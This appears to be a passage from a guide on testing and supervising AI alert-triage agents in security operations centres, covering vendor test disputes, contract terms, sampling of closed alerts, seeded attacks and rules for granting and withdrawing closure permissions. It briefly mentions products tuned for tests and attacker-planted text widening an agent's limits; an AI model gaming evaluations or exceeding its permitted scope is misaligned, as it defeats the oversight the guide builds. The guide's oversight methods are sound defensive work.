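A seller's licence may forbid customers from testing its product or publishing the results. If a tester and a seller have not agreed on terms, they can end up in court. In February 2017, CrowdStrike sued to stop NSS Labs, a testing company in Texas, from publishing a report that gave CrowdStrike's Falcon product a poor rating of "Caution". CrowdStrike claimed that NSS Labs had obtained the software illegally, had not finished the test and had ignored an instruction to stop, Dark Reading reported. It also accused NSS Labs of breach of contract, according to SecurityWeek's *CrowdStrike Vs NSS Labs, Round 2*. The court refused to block the report.

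NSS Labs filed its own lawsuit in September 2018 against CrowdStrike, two other security companies and an industry group that sets testing standards. It alleged that they had conspired to boycott NSS Labs, and that sellers such as CrowdStrike used licence agreements to restrict comparative tests, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike responds to NSS Labs lawsuit over product testing*.

NSS Labs withdrew its Falcon results in 2019 as part of a confidential settlement and apologised to CrowdStrike, according to Dark Reading's *NSS Labs Admits Its Test of CrowdStrike Falcon Was 'Inaccurate'* (2019). That August, a judge dismissed NSS Labs' competition claims, partly because it had not shown that the alleged conspiracy damaged the market, TechTarget reported. NSS Labs could have amended its complaint but dropped the case in December. Neither case appears to have resolved whether a licence may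 forbid independent testing, so a SOC should not rely on winning that argument in court.

It is much safer to get the seller's written permission before buying or renewing, when the SOC has the most influence. The permission should name the verifier, allow replays and seeded attacks, and state that the seller cannot stop the test once it has begun. It should also give the SOC and the verifier the right to publish the results, whatever they are.

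The NSS Labs retraction also shows that sellers are sometimes right when they say a test was faulty. The seller should have a fixed time, perhaps 30 days, to review the evidence behind each alleged miss and point out errors. The verifier can then correct real mistakes and publish the seller's reply to the findings that stand. If a seller allows testing but not publication, a private test is still useful to the SOC, but other buyers will learn the result only if the seller likes it.

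### Confidential logs

The telemetry may contain employees' browsing history, customers' names and details of weaknesses that an attacker could use. The simplest protection is to have the verifier work on the SOC's own machines through an account that can read the logs but not change or export them. If the logs must leave the SOC, it can replace each name and address with the same substitute throughout, as described in the section on replays.

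The contract should state whether the verifier may send log data to an AI model run by another company. It should set a date for deleting any copies of the data and forbid the verifier from using the data for other clients. The seller should not receive the test alerts and their labels in bulk, because it could tune the agent to them before the next test. It can instead examine the disputed alerts in a supervised session.

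If the verifier discovers an attack that is still going on, it must tell the SOC immediately, even if this interrupts the test. The agent's original verdict is already on record, so the alert still counts as a miss.

### The version under test

The contract should identify the agent in as much detail as a replay record and list its connected data sources. The verifier should test the configuration the SOC runs, because a special copy supplied by the seller may be tuned for the test, as with "MITRE mode".

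A test result becomes less reliable once the seller updates the product, even if the model stays the same. Elastic's changes raised its agents' score, but an update could also lower a product's score. Outside tests are also slow. SE Labs began testing for PIVOT in July 2026 and expects to publish six months later, by which time some of the products will probably have changed.

The SOC can require the seller to give notice before changing the model, prompts or tools. The verifier can keep a set of labelled alerts that the seller has never seen and rerun the agent on them after each major change. If the agent scores much worse, the SOC would have reason to suspend automatic closures until a fuller test is done. An unchanged score is weaker evidence, since the change may have affected kinds of alert that are not in the set.

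### What the verifier's report must contain

Readers need enough detail to recalculate the main figures. The entries below are for an invented agent.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Who paid | The customer's internal audit department, at a fixed fee |
| Version | Product and model versions, with settings and data sources listed in an appendix |
| Sample | 120 alerts from 15 attacks, and 1,000 harmless alerts drawn at random from three months of closed and escalated alerts |
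| Labels | The attacker's log for seeded attacks, and two experts working separately for all other alerts |
| Misses | The agent closed 6 of the 120 attack alerts (5%) and every alert from 1 of the 15 attacks (7%) |
| Needless escalations | 50 of the 1,000 harmless alerts (5%) |
| Uncertainty | 95% confidence interval of 2% to 11% for misses by alert and 1% to 30% for misses by attack |
| Exclusions | 8 further attack alerts, because the agent's investigations crashed |

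Counting the excluded alerts could double the miss rate. If the product closes an alert when an investigation crashes, the agent closed 14 of 128 attack alerts, or 11%. If the product escalates the alert instead, the agent closed 6 of 128, or just under 5%. The report should therefore describe what the product does after a crash in live use and list any kinds of alert the verifier did not test.

The interval for the per-alert miss rate is also too narrow, because alerts from the same attack are not independent. The per-attack interval avoids this problem but runs from 1% to 30%, so the customer still can't tell whether the agent misses few attacks or many. A seller might quote the 5% alone, so the contract should require anyone who quotes the miss rate to include the number of attacks and the interval.

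## Sampling closed alerts and deciding what the agent may close

An agent that did well in a replay can still miss attacks in live operation, where nobody knows the correct verdicts in advance. To find out how often this happens, the SOC has to reinvestigate a sample of the closed alerts, and the sample must be far larger than most people would guess. The SOC then uses the results to decide which types of alert the agent may close without human review.

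### Why reviewing escalated alerts reveals no misses

Analysts investigate the alerts that the agent escalates, so a SOC soon learns how many of those were false alarms. Their investigations can't reveal the attacks that the agent missed, because it closed those alerts. Even if the agent closed nine out of ten alerts about real attacks, the analysts' records would show no misses.

Medical statisticians call this problem verification bias. Doctors usually order a biopsy only when a scan looks abnormal, so few patients with normal scans learn whether they have the disease. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an invented example with 500 patients. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy and 50 of those have cancer. Of the 400 with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy and 5 have cancer.

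Among the patients with biopsies, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers and missed 9%. But doctors biopsied three-quarters of the patients with abnormal scans and only a tenth of those with normal ones. Scaling up both groups to account for the patients without biopsies gives about 67 detected cancers and 50 missed ones, so the scan missed about 43%. A SOC that never reopens closed alerts can't make this correction, because it has found no missed cases to scale up.

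According to *Verification bias* (Catalog of Bias), the remedy is to give the conclusive test to a random sample of patients. A SOC can do the equivalent by drawing closed alerts at random and having experts investigate them afresh. If analysts instead choose the closures that look odd to them, the results won't represent the other closures. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* (De Groot et al., 2011) makes the same point about patients. The estimated share of normal results that are truly normal, which corresponds to closure reliability, stays unbiased if the choice of whom to check depends only on the test result, but can become biased if other information about the patient influences that choice.

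*AI Decision Review Guidelines*, a published set of procedures for SOC analysts, calls for daily random checks of closed and escalated alerts and weekly reviews of particular alert types. It also has the SOC track how often reviewers reverse a closure. The SOC should calculate that rate from the daily checks alone, because the weekly reviews concentrate on suspected problems. Analysts record the AI's decision alongside their own assessment on the feedback form, whereas the expert review described earlier hides the agent's verdict. Mixing some escalated alerts into the sample helps keep the verdict hidden.

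### What 3,000 clean reviews show

Suppose the agent closes 100,000 alerts in a month, and the SOC confirms that 200 of the alerts the agent escalated came from attacks. Experts review a random sample of 3,000 of the closed alerts and find no attacks.

If a share p of the closed alerts came from attacks, the chance of finding none in n reviews would be (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so if none are found, 3/n is the highest share still plausible at 95% confidence. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication, for samples of more than 30 patients.

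Here, 3/3,000 is 0.1%, or about 100 of the 100,000 closed alerts. Closure reliability is therefore at least 99.9%, but if the agent closed 100 attack alerts and escalated 200, its miss rate is 100/300, or 33%. The table shows the bounds for larger and smaller samples if they were also clean. The hours assume 30 minutes per review and one reviewer per alert.

| Clean reviews | Possible misses, at most | Closure reliability, at least | Miss rate, at most | Hours of review |
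|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | About 300 | 99.7% | 60% | 500 |
| 3,000 | About 100 | 99.9% | 33% | 1,500 |
| 10,000 | 28 | 99.97% | 12% | 5,000 |
| 24,000 | 10 | 99.99% | 5% | 12,000 |

To show a miss rate under 5%, the SOC has to rule out 11 or more misses. Under the 3/n rule, this would take about 28,500 reviews, but the rule assumes the sample is a tiny part of the whole. Here, 24,000 reviews are enough because they cover nearly a quarter of the month's closures.

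A sample with no missed attacks is not strong evidence that the agent is fairly good. If the agent had closed 50 attack alerts, a miss rate of 20%, a review of 3,000 closed alerts would still have a 22% chance of finding none of them.

One miss in 3,000 reviews would suggest about 33 misses among all the closed alerts and raise the upper limit from 100 to about 158. Cronin and Vickers found that a single missed case can also change the results of medical studies considerably. One study reported, after correcting for verification bias, that a test for the virus that causes cervical cancer detected every case. If doctors had found one missed case among the patients they examined, the corrected detection rate would have been 70%.

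These calculations also assume that reviewers recognise every attack they see. If they recognise only 80%, a clean sample of 3,000 is consistent with up to 125 misses instead of 100, and the miss rate could be as high as 38%. The count of 200 needs checking too, because false alarms counted as attacks would make the miss rate look lower than it is.

### How many seeded attacks to run

Random sampling takes many hours because nearly every alert in the sample is harmless. With seeded attacks, every case tests whether the agent misses attacks. If the SOC stages 60 attacks and the agent catches them all, the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of 5% for its miss rate. Even at ten hours per attack, including tracing the alerts, this would take 600 hours, compared with 12,000 for random sampling.

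The SOC should choose the number of attacks before starting and allow for a possible miss. The table gives the number needed for 95% confidence that the true miss rate is no higher than the limit.

| Limit on the miss rate | Attacks needed with no misses | With one miss | With two misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 2% | 149 | 236 | 313 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

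A tester who stops at 59 alerts if there are no misses, but continues to 93 after a miss, gives the agent two chances to pass, which lowers the confidence below 95%.

*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a literature survey, suggests that developers report how much a system shortens the analysts' queue at a fixed miss rate, such as 2% or less. The 2% row matches this measure. A seller would need at least 149 varied attacks to support a claimed miss rate of 2% or less.

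The attacks have to differ, because running the same script 60 times mostly shows how the agent handles that script. The limit also applies only to the types of attack in the test, in the proportions tested. If the 60 are ten attacks of each of six types, a result with no misses still allows a miss rate of up to 26% for any single type.

In the replay by Tsegai and colleagues, AIDA missed only 3.1% of attack alerts overall, and 99.3% of its closures were correct. But it closed all three alerts from scans for services running on the network. Three alerts are too few to estimate the miss rate for such scans, which could be anywhere from 29% to 100%. Someone who saw only the overall figures would not have known to investigate these scans.

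Neither method can replace the other, because seeded attacks measure the miss rate fairly precisely but only for attacks that the SOC thought of, while random sampling can find an attack that nobody anticipated. A SOC could run five seeded attacks a month throughout the year and draw a random sample every day. It can combine results over time only while the agent stays the same. If the seller replaces the model in July, the results of the 30 seeded attacks from January to June apply only to the old version.

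### Sampling more heavily where misses are likely

The SOC can also improve its random sample by drawing more alerts from groups likely to contain misses. *Needle in a Haystack* (2020) covers several ways to do this when the cases of interest are extremely rare, including one that adjusts the selection as results come in. The simplest is stratified sampling, in which the SOC divides closed alerts into groups and samples each group at its own rate.

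Some groups of closed alerts are worth sampling more heavily, such as alerts about administrators' accounts, alerts the agent closed after its searches found nothing, and alerts on which a second model disagreed. Every closed alert must belong to a group and have some chance of selection.

In this invented example, the SOC puts 5,000 of the month's 100,000 closures in a high-risk group and reviews 1,500 alerts from each group.

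| Group | Closed alerts | Reviewed | Misses found | Closed alerts per review | Estimated misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 5,000 | 1,500 | 6 | 3.3 | 20 |
| All others | 95,000 | 1,500 | 0 | 63.3 | 0 |
| Total | 100,000 | 3,000 | 6 | | 20 |

Ignoring the groups, 6 misses in 3,000 reviews would imply 200 misses in the whole month and a miss rate of 50%. This is far too high, because half the reviews came from the riskiest twentieth of the alerts. Reweighting corrects for that by multiplying each group's misses by the number of closed alerts per review in that group, which gives 20 misses and a miss rate of 20/220, or 9%.

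If there were 20 misses, an ordinary random sample of 3,000 would have had a 54% chance of finding none. The stratified sample found six, which is enough for the SOC to look for a common cause. But it leaves more uncertainty about the low-risk group, which could still contain up to about 190 misses even though 1,500 reviews found none. If reviewers had found one miss there, the estimated total would have risen from 20 to 83. Stratified sampling therefore works well only if the SOC is right about which alerts are risky, and the SOC should review enough low-risk alerts to find out when it is wrong.

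### The elusion test in legal document review

Lawyers face the same problem when they use software to search millions of documents for evidence they must hand to the other side. EDRM/Duke Law's *Technology Assisted Review (TAR) Guidelines* (2019) describe a check in which reviewers take a random sample of the documents the software predicts are irrelevant and count how many are relevant. The relevant share of the sample is the elusion rate, which corresponds to the share of closed alerts that are really attacks.

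The elusion rate can be low even when software misses many relevant documents, just as closure reliability can be high even when an agent misses attacks. In an example from the EDRM/Duke Law guidelines, software has to find 16,000 of the 20,000 relevant documents in a set of 200,000. If it discarded 180,000 documents, including the other 4,000 relevant ones, the elusion rate would be only 2.2%, but the software would have missed 20% of the relevant documents. The guidelines therefore combine the elusion rate with the number of relevant documents found, as in the calculation with 200 caught attack alerts.

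Lawyers often accept a miss rate of 15% to 25% because the law requires a reasonable search, not a perfect one. A SOC has no reason to adopt that figure, but it should follow the next step in the guidelines, which is to examine how important the missed documents are.

Courts have ordered elusion tests. In *O2COOL v. Deal Genius*, the court required Deal Genius to sample the documents its searches had not picked out, according to FindLaw. These tests are appealing partly because they take less work. Sampling a whole collection becomes burdensome when relevant documents are rare, according to ACEDS's *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size*.

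*The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, a later article by Douglas Forrest for ACEDS, an association of specialists in electronic evidence, is much more critical. Forrest argues that the test looks for mistakes only among the discarded documents. In his hypothetical collection of 5 million documents, people read 1 million and mark 250,000 as relevant, and the software discards the other 4 million. A sample of the discarded documents suggests that 80,000 are relevant, so the review seems to have found 76% of all relevant documents. But further samples show that the human reviewers rejected about 300,000 relevant documents and accepted 25,000 irrelevant ones, so the true figure is 37%.

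The problem Forrest describes is real, although he advises plaintiffs' lawyers, who benefit when courts demand stricter tests from defendants. He cites two cases in which courts rejected an elusion sample as the only check. He also quotes a 2026 study by the law firm Redgrave, in which an elusion test indicated that 100% of the relevant documents had been found, while a blind review of the whole collection put the figure at 64%.

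Sampling the agent's closures is the right way to judge the agent, but a SOC can also miss attacks when a fixed rule closes an alert before the agent sees it, or when an analyst wrongly closes one that the agent escalated. To find out how many attack alerts it misses in total, the SOC has to sample those closures as well.

### Acceptance sampling and Expel's daily checks

Factories use acceptance sampling to decide whether to ship a batch of goods. An inspector checks a random sample and rejects the batch if the sample contains more than a set number of defects. *How to measure SOC quality* (Peters and Hencinski, 2021) explains how Expel, a company that monitors other organisations' systems, applied ISO 2859-1, the international standard for this kind of sampling, to its analysts' work.

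Expel treats a day's alerts as a batch. In Peters and Hencinski's example, analysts handle about 500 alerts a day, and an inspector reviews 20 of them. The batch fails if more than four of those 20 contain a defect. Software draws the alerts at random from the day and night shifts, and the inspector follows a check sheet so that all inspectors apply the same standard. Expel records the defects and looks for patterns. When it found that analysts were investigating alerts from Amazon's cloud service in different ways, it automated part of that work.

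The method is good at finding widespread problems like this one but much too weak to find rare misses. Even if a fifth of the day's work were defective, the sample would pass about 63% of the time. If the 500 alerts included two wrongly closed attacks, the sample would have only an 8% chance of including either. Even if one were drawn, the day would still pass if there were no more than three other defects in the sample.

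A SOC could fix the second problem by treating missed attacks differently from other defects. Microsoft's guidance on acceptance sampling divides defects into critical, major and minor, and a single critical defect can be enough to reject a batch. Wrongly closing an alert about a real attack should count as critical, while a badly written reason for a correct closure might count as minor.

A single day's sample is unlikely to include a missed attack, but the samples accumulate. At 20 alerts a day, Expel's inspectors would review 7,300 alerts in a year. If they found no missed attacks, the 3/n rule would give an upper limit of about 75 missed attacks among the year's 182,500 alerts, provided the quality of the work had not changed.

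Expel has since moved from random samples to having AI assess all of its analysts' work against written criteria, according to its *How does SOC quality management balance speed and accuracy?* (2026). In a SOC that uses a triage agent, low scores from such an AI would be a sensible way to define the high-risk group. Experts would still need to investigate some alerts with high scores, because the AI may make the same mistakes as the agent.

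Expel also recommends tracking alerts whose verdict changes after closure, usually because an investigation connects them to an incident. The SOC learns about these misses with little extra work. It should add them to the record of known misses but exclude them from the random-sample calculation, because they weren't selected at random.

### When the agent may close an alert unseen

A SOC may reasonably tolerate some misses if reviewing every alert would cost more than the attacks would. This gives a rule for each type of alert. Let the agent close it unseen only if

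chance that a closed alert is an attack × cost of missing the attack < cost of reviewing the alert.

Elastic estimates that an analyst would have spent at least 15 minutes on an alert that its first agent closed. At $60 an hour, that time costs $15. If missing an attack costs $200,000 on average, the highest acceptable chance that a closed alert is a real attack is 15/200,000, or about 1 in 13,300. By the 3/n rule, the SOC needs about 40,000 reviews with no missed attacks to show that the chance is no higher.

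| Average cost of a missed attack | Highest acceptable chance | Clean reviews needed |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 1 in 667 | 2,000 |
| $200,000 | 1 in 13,333 | 40,000 |
| $5,000,000 | 1 in 333,333 | 1,000,000 |

The harm from a missed attack is the extra damage caused by closing the alert. If the same attack usually sets off several other alerts, analysts will probably catch it anyway and the extra damage will be small. Expel advises SOCs to look for incidents they caught through a single alert, since one mistake would have let the attacker through. The types of alert that caught those incidents should be among the last the agent is allowed to close.

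The SOC should apply the rule separately to each type of alert, because the average across all types can meet the limit even when one type doesn't. Suppose an agent closes 99,000 alerts of a type where 1 in 100,000 is an attack, and 1,000 of another type where 1 in 200 is. Across all 100,000 alerts, about 1 in 16,700 is an attack, which meets the limit. But the smaller group probably contains five attacks, which would cost $1 million in total, and analysts could have reviewed the whole group for $15,000.

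Showing that one type of alert meets the limit would take 40,000 reviews and cost $600,000. If the agent closed 1,000 such alerts a month, the SOC would have to review every one for more than three years. The strict version of the test is therefore impractical for most types.

It may also be stricter than the cost rule requires, because the 3/n limit is a pessimistic figure and the rule calls for an average. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that using 95% limits out of caution can backfire in decisions about costs. They prefer to combine the sample with what people already know about the risk.

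However, the number of reviews needed depends heavily on the starting assumption. If every rate seemed equally likely beforehand, the average estimate after n clean reviews would be 1/(n + 2), and about 13,300 reviews would be enough. Another common assumption, which gives extra weight to rates near 0% and 100%, reduces the number to about 6,700. Neither assumption reflects any knowledge of the alerts being reviewed.

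It is more useful to estimate separately how often this type of alert comes from an attack and how often the agent misses such attacks. Suppose experts review 3,000 random alerts of one type, including any that the agent escalates, and find no attacks. Then at most about 1 in 1,000 comes from an attack. If the agent also catches 60 out of 60 varied seeded attacks that set off this type of alert, its miss rate is at most 5%. Multiplying the two rates gives at most about 1 missed attack per 20,000 alerts, which is below the limit of 1 in 13,300.

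The SOC would need 3,000 reviews and 60 seeded attacks instead of 40,000 reviews, but it would have to assume that the agent does as well against real attacks as against seeded ones. Each of the two limits has a 5% chance of being wrong, so they hold together with only 90% confidence. For a type of alert where a miss could cost millions, neither method is likely to provide enough evidence, and a person should keep reviewing the closures.

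### Granting and withdrawing permission

Each SOC has to gather this evidence for itself, because published research contains little of it. Only 9 of the 87 main studies reviewed in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* used real SOC data or took place in a working SOC. The survey also finds that models trained in one SOC consistently do worse in others, for instance because they have learned that a particular machine is a harmless scanner.

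Sellers often describe expanding an agent's permissions as customers gain experience with it. Dropzone AI, for example, says analysts can give its agent more freedom to act as their trust in it increases. But a few months without a visible incident can increase trust without showing that the agent is reliable, because missed attacks go unnoticed too. It is safer to write down in advance the conditions for each increase in the agent's freedom.

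1. Run the agent beside the analysts. They decide every alert without seeing its verdicts, and an independent expert settles the disagreements. The SOC also samples alerts that both would have closed, and runs its seeded attacks.
2. Permit one type of alert. A good candidate is common, cheap to get wrong and rarely the only warning of an attack. Software outside the model should enforce the limit, so that neither a mistake by the model nor text planted by an attacker can widen it. Elastic already tags its detection rules to control which checks run, and a similar tag could control which alerts the agent may close.
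3. Keep sampling. The SOC draws closed alerts every day and seeds new attacks every month, then considers another type of alert only when the first has met its conditions.
4. Retest after each change. This includes changes to the SOC as well as the agent, such as a new source of logs or the purchase of another company. EDRM/Duke Law give lawyers a similar warning that earlier statistics may be out of date once they add new documents to a collection.
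5. Withdraw permission when a stated trigger occurs. Analysts take over that type of alert immediately, and the SOC searches the agent's past closures for similar mistakes.

The trigger also needs to be calculated, because random sampling alone could take many months to reveal that the agent has become much worse. Suppose that 1 in 1,333 closed alerts of a permitted type is an attack, ten times the limit in the example above. If the SOC reviews 250 closed alerts of that type a month, it has only a 17% chance of finding an attack in any given month.

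Seeded attacks reveal a decline in the agent's performance sooner. If an update raises the agent's miss rate from 5% to 40%, it has a 92% chance of missing at least one of five attacks seeded in the following month. But an agent whose miss rate was still 5% would miss at least one of the five in 23% of months, so withdrawing permission for everything after one miss would cause many unnecessary interruptions. Waiting for two misses would cut false alarms to about 2% of months, but it would detect the decline only 66% of the time.

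A reasonable compromise is to suspend automatic closure for one type of alert after the agent misses a seeded attack of that type, and to suspend all automatic closures after it misses two seeded attacks in the same month. If the agent wrongly closes a real attack, the SOC should also suspend automatic closure for that type until it knows why. Other triggers, such as an unannounced change of model or a backlog of reviews, don't depend on chance. If nobody has time to check the sample, the SOC no longer has evidence that the closures are safe.

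Withdrawing the agent's permission to close alerts works only if the SOC can undo what the agent did and still has enough analysts to take over. SentinelOne says customers can trace and override every action its AI takes, according to Help Net Security. A SOC should test whether it can undo closures before it needs to, by reopening a week's closures of one alert type and checking that the evidence is still available. A SOC that has cut staff to match the lighter workload may find the permission hard to withdraw.

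### Comparing the agent with existing practice

A strong argument for letting agents close alerts is that many alerts get no review. SentinelOne claims that its Purple AI investigates nearly three times as many alerts as analysts reach by hand. Elastic's *How to reduce alert overload in defence SOCs* cites a 2024 survey in which 62% of alerts were ignored. Both companies sell automation, and the survey figure is second-hand, but the problem they describe is common. An agent that misses 20% of attack alerts may still be an improvement if analysts never open most of the queue.

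The size of the improvement depends on which alerts the analysts leave unread. Suppose they read 38% of alerts and recognise 90% of the attack alerts they read. Suppose also that the agent misses 20% of attack alerts and that analysts review everything it escalates.

| Arrangement | Attack alerts missed |
|---|---|
| Analysts read a random 38% of alerts | 66% |
| Agent screens all alerts, and analysts read only what it escalates | 28% |
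| Analysts read the 38% that look most serious, which include 85% of attack alerts | 24% |
| Analysts read the same 38%, and the agent screens the rest | 13% |

If analysts choose which alerts to read at random, handing all the alerts to the agent makes detection much better. If they choose well, it makes detection slightly worse but saves them a lot of reading. The best result comes from having analysts continue their reviews and giving the agent only the alerts that nobody would have read. In a SOC with 10,000 alerts, this would add about 310 needless escalations, or 155 hours of work, if the agent escalated 5% of the harmless alerts it was given.

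Even an agent with a fairly high miss rate can help with alerts that analysts would otherwise leave unread, because the alternative is no check at all. The main danger is that its false alarms take up time that analysts would have spent on more serious alerts. This supports using an agent to investigate unread alerts, but it does not justify removing reviews that analysts already do. Removing those reviews must pass the cost rule.

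Some evidence suggests that automatic triage can save a great deal of work. *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)* (Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette, 2025) describes a system that cut the number of alerts shown to analysts in a working SOC by 61% over six months, with a stated false-negative rate of 1.36%. Two of its three authors work for the security company Sophos. Wei and colleagues explain that AACT learns from analysts' past actions, so a buyer should ask, as with CrowdStrike's accuracy figure, whether those actions also supplied the answers used to calculate the error rate.

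To compare the agent fairly with its existing practice, the SOC has to measure both in the same way. It can mix random samples of alerts that the agent closed, alerts that analysts closed and alerts that nobody opened, then have the same experts investigate them all without knowing which group each alert came from. The SOC should sample the analyst-closed and unopened alerts before the agent takes over, because afterwards there may be too few to show how well the old practice worked.
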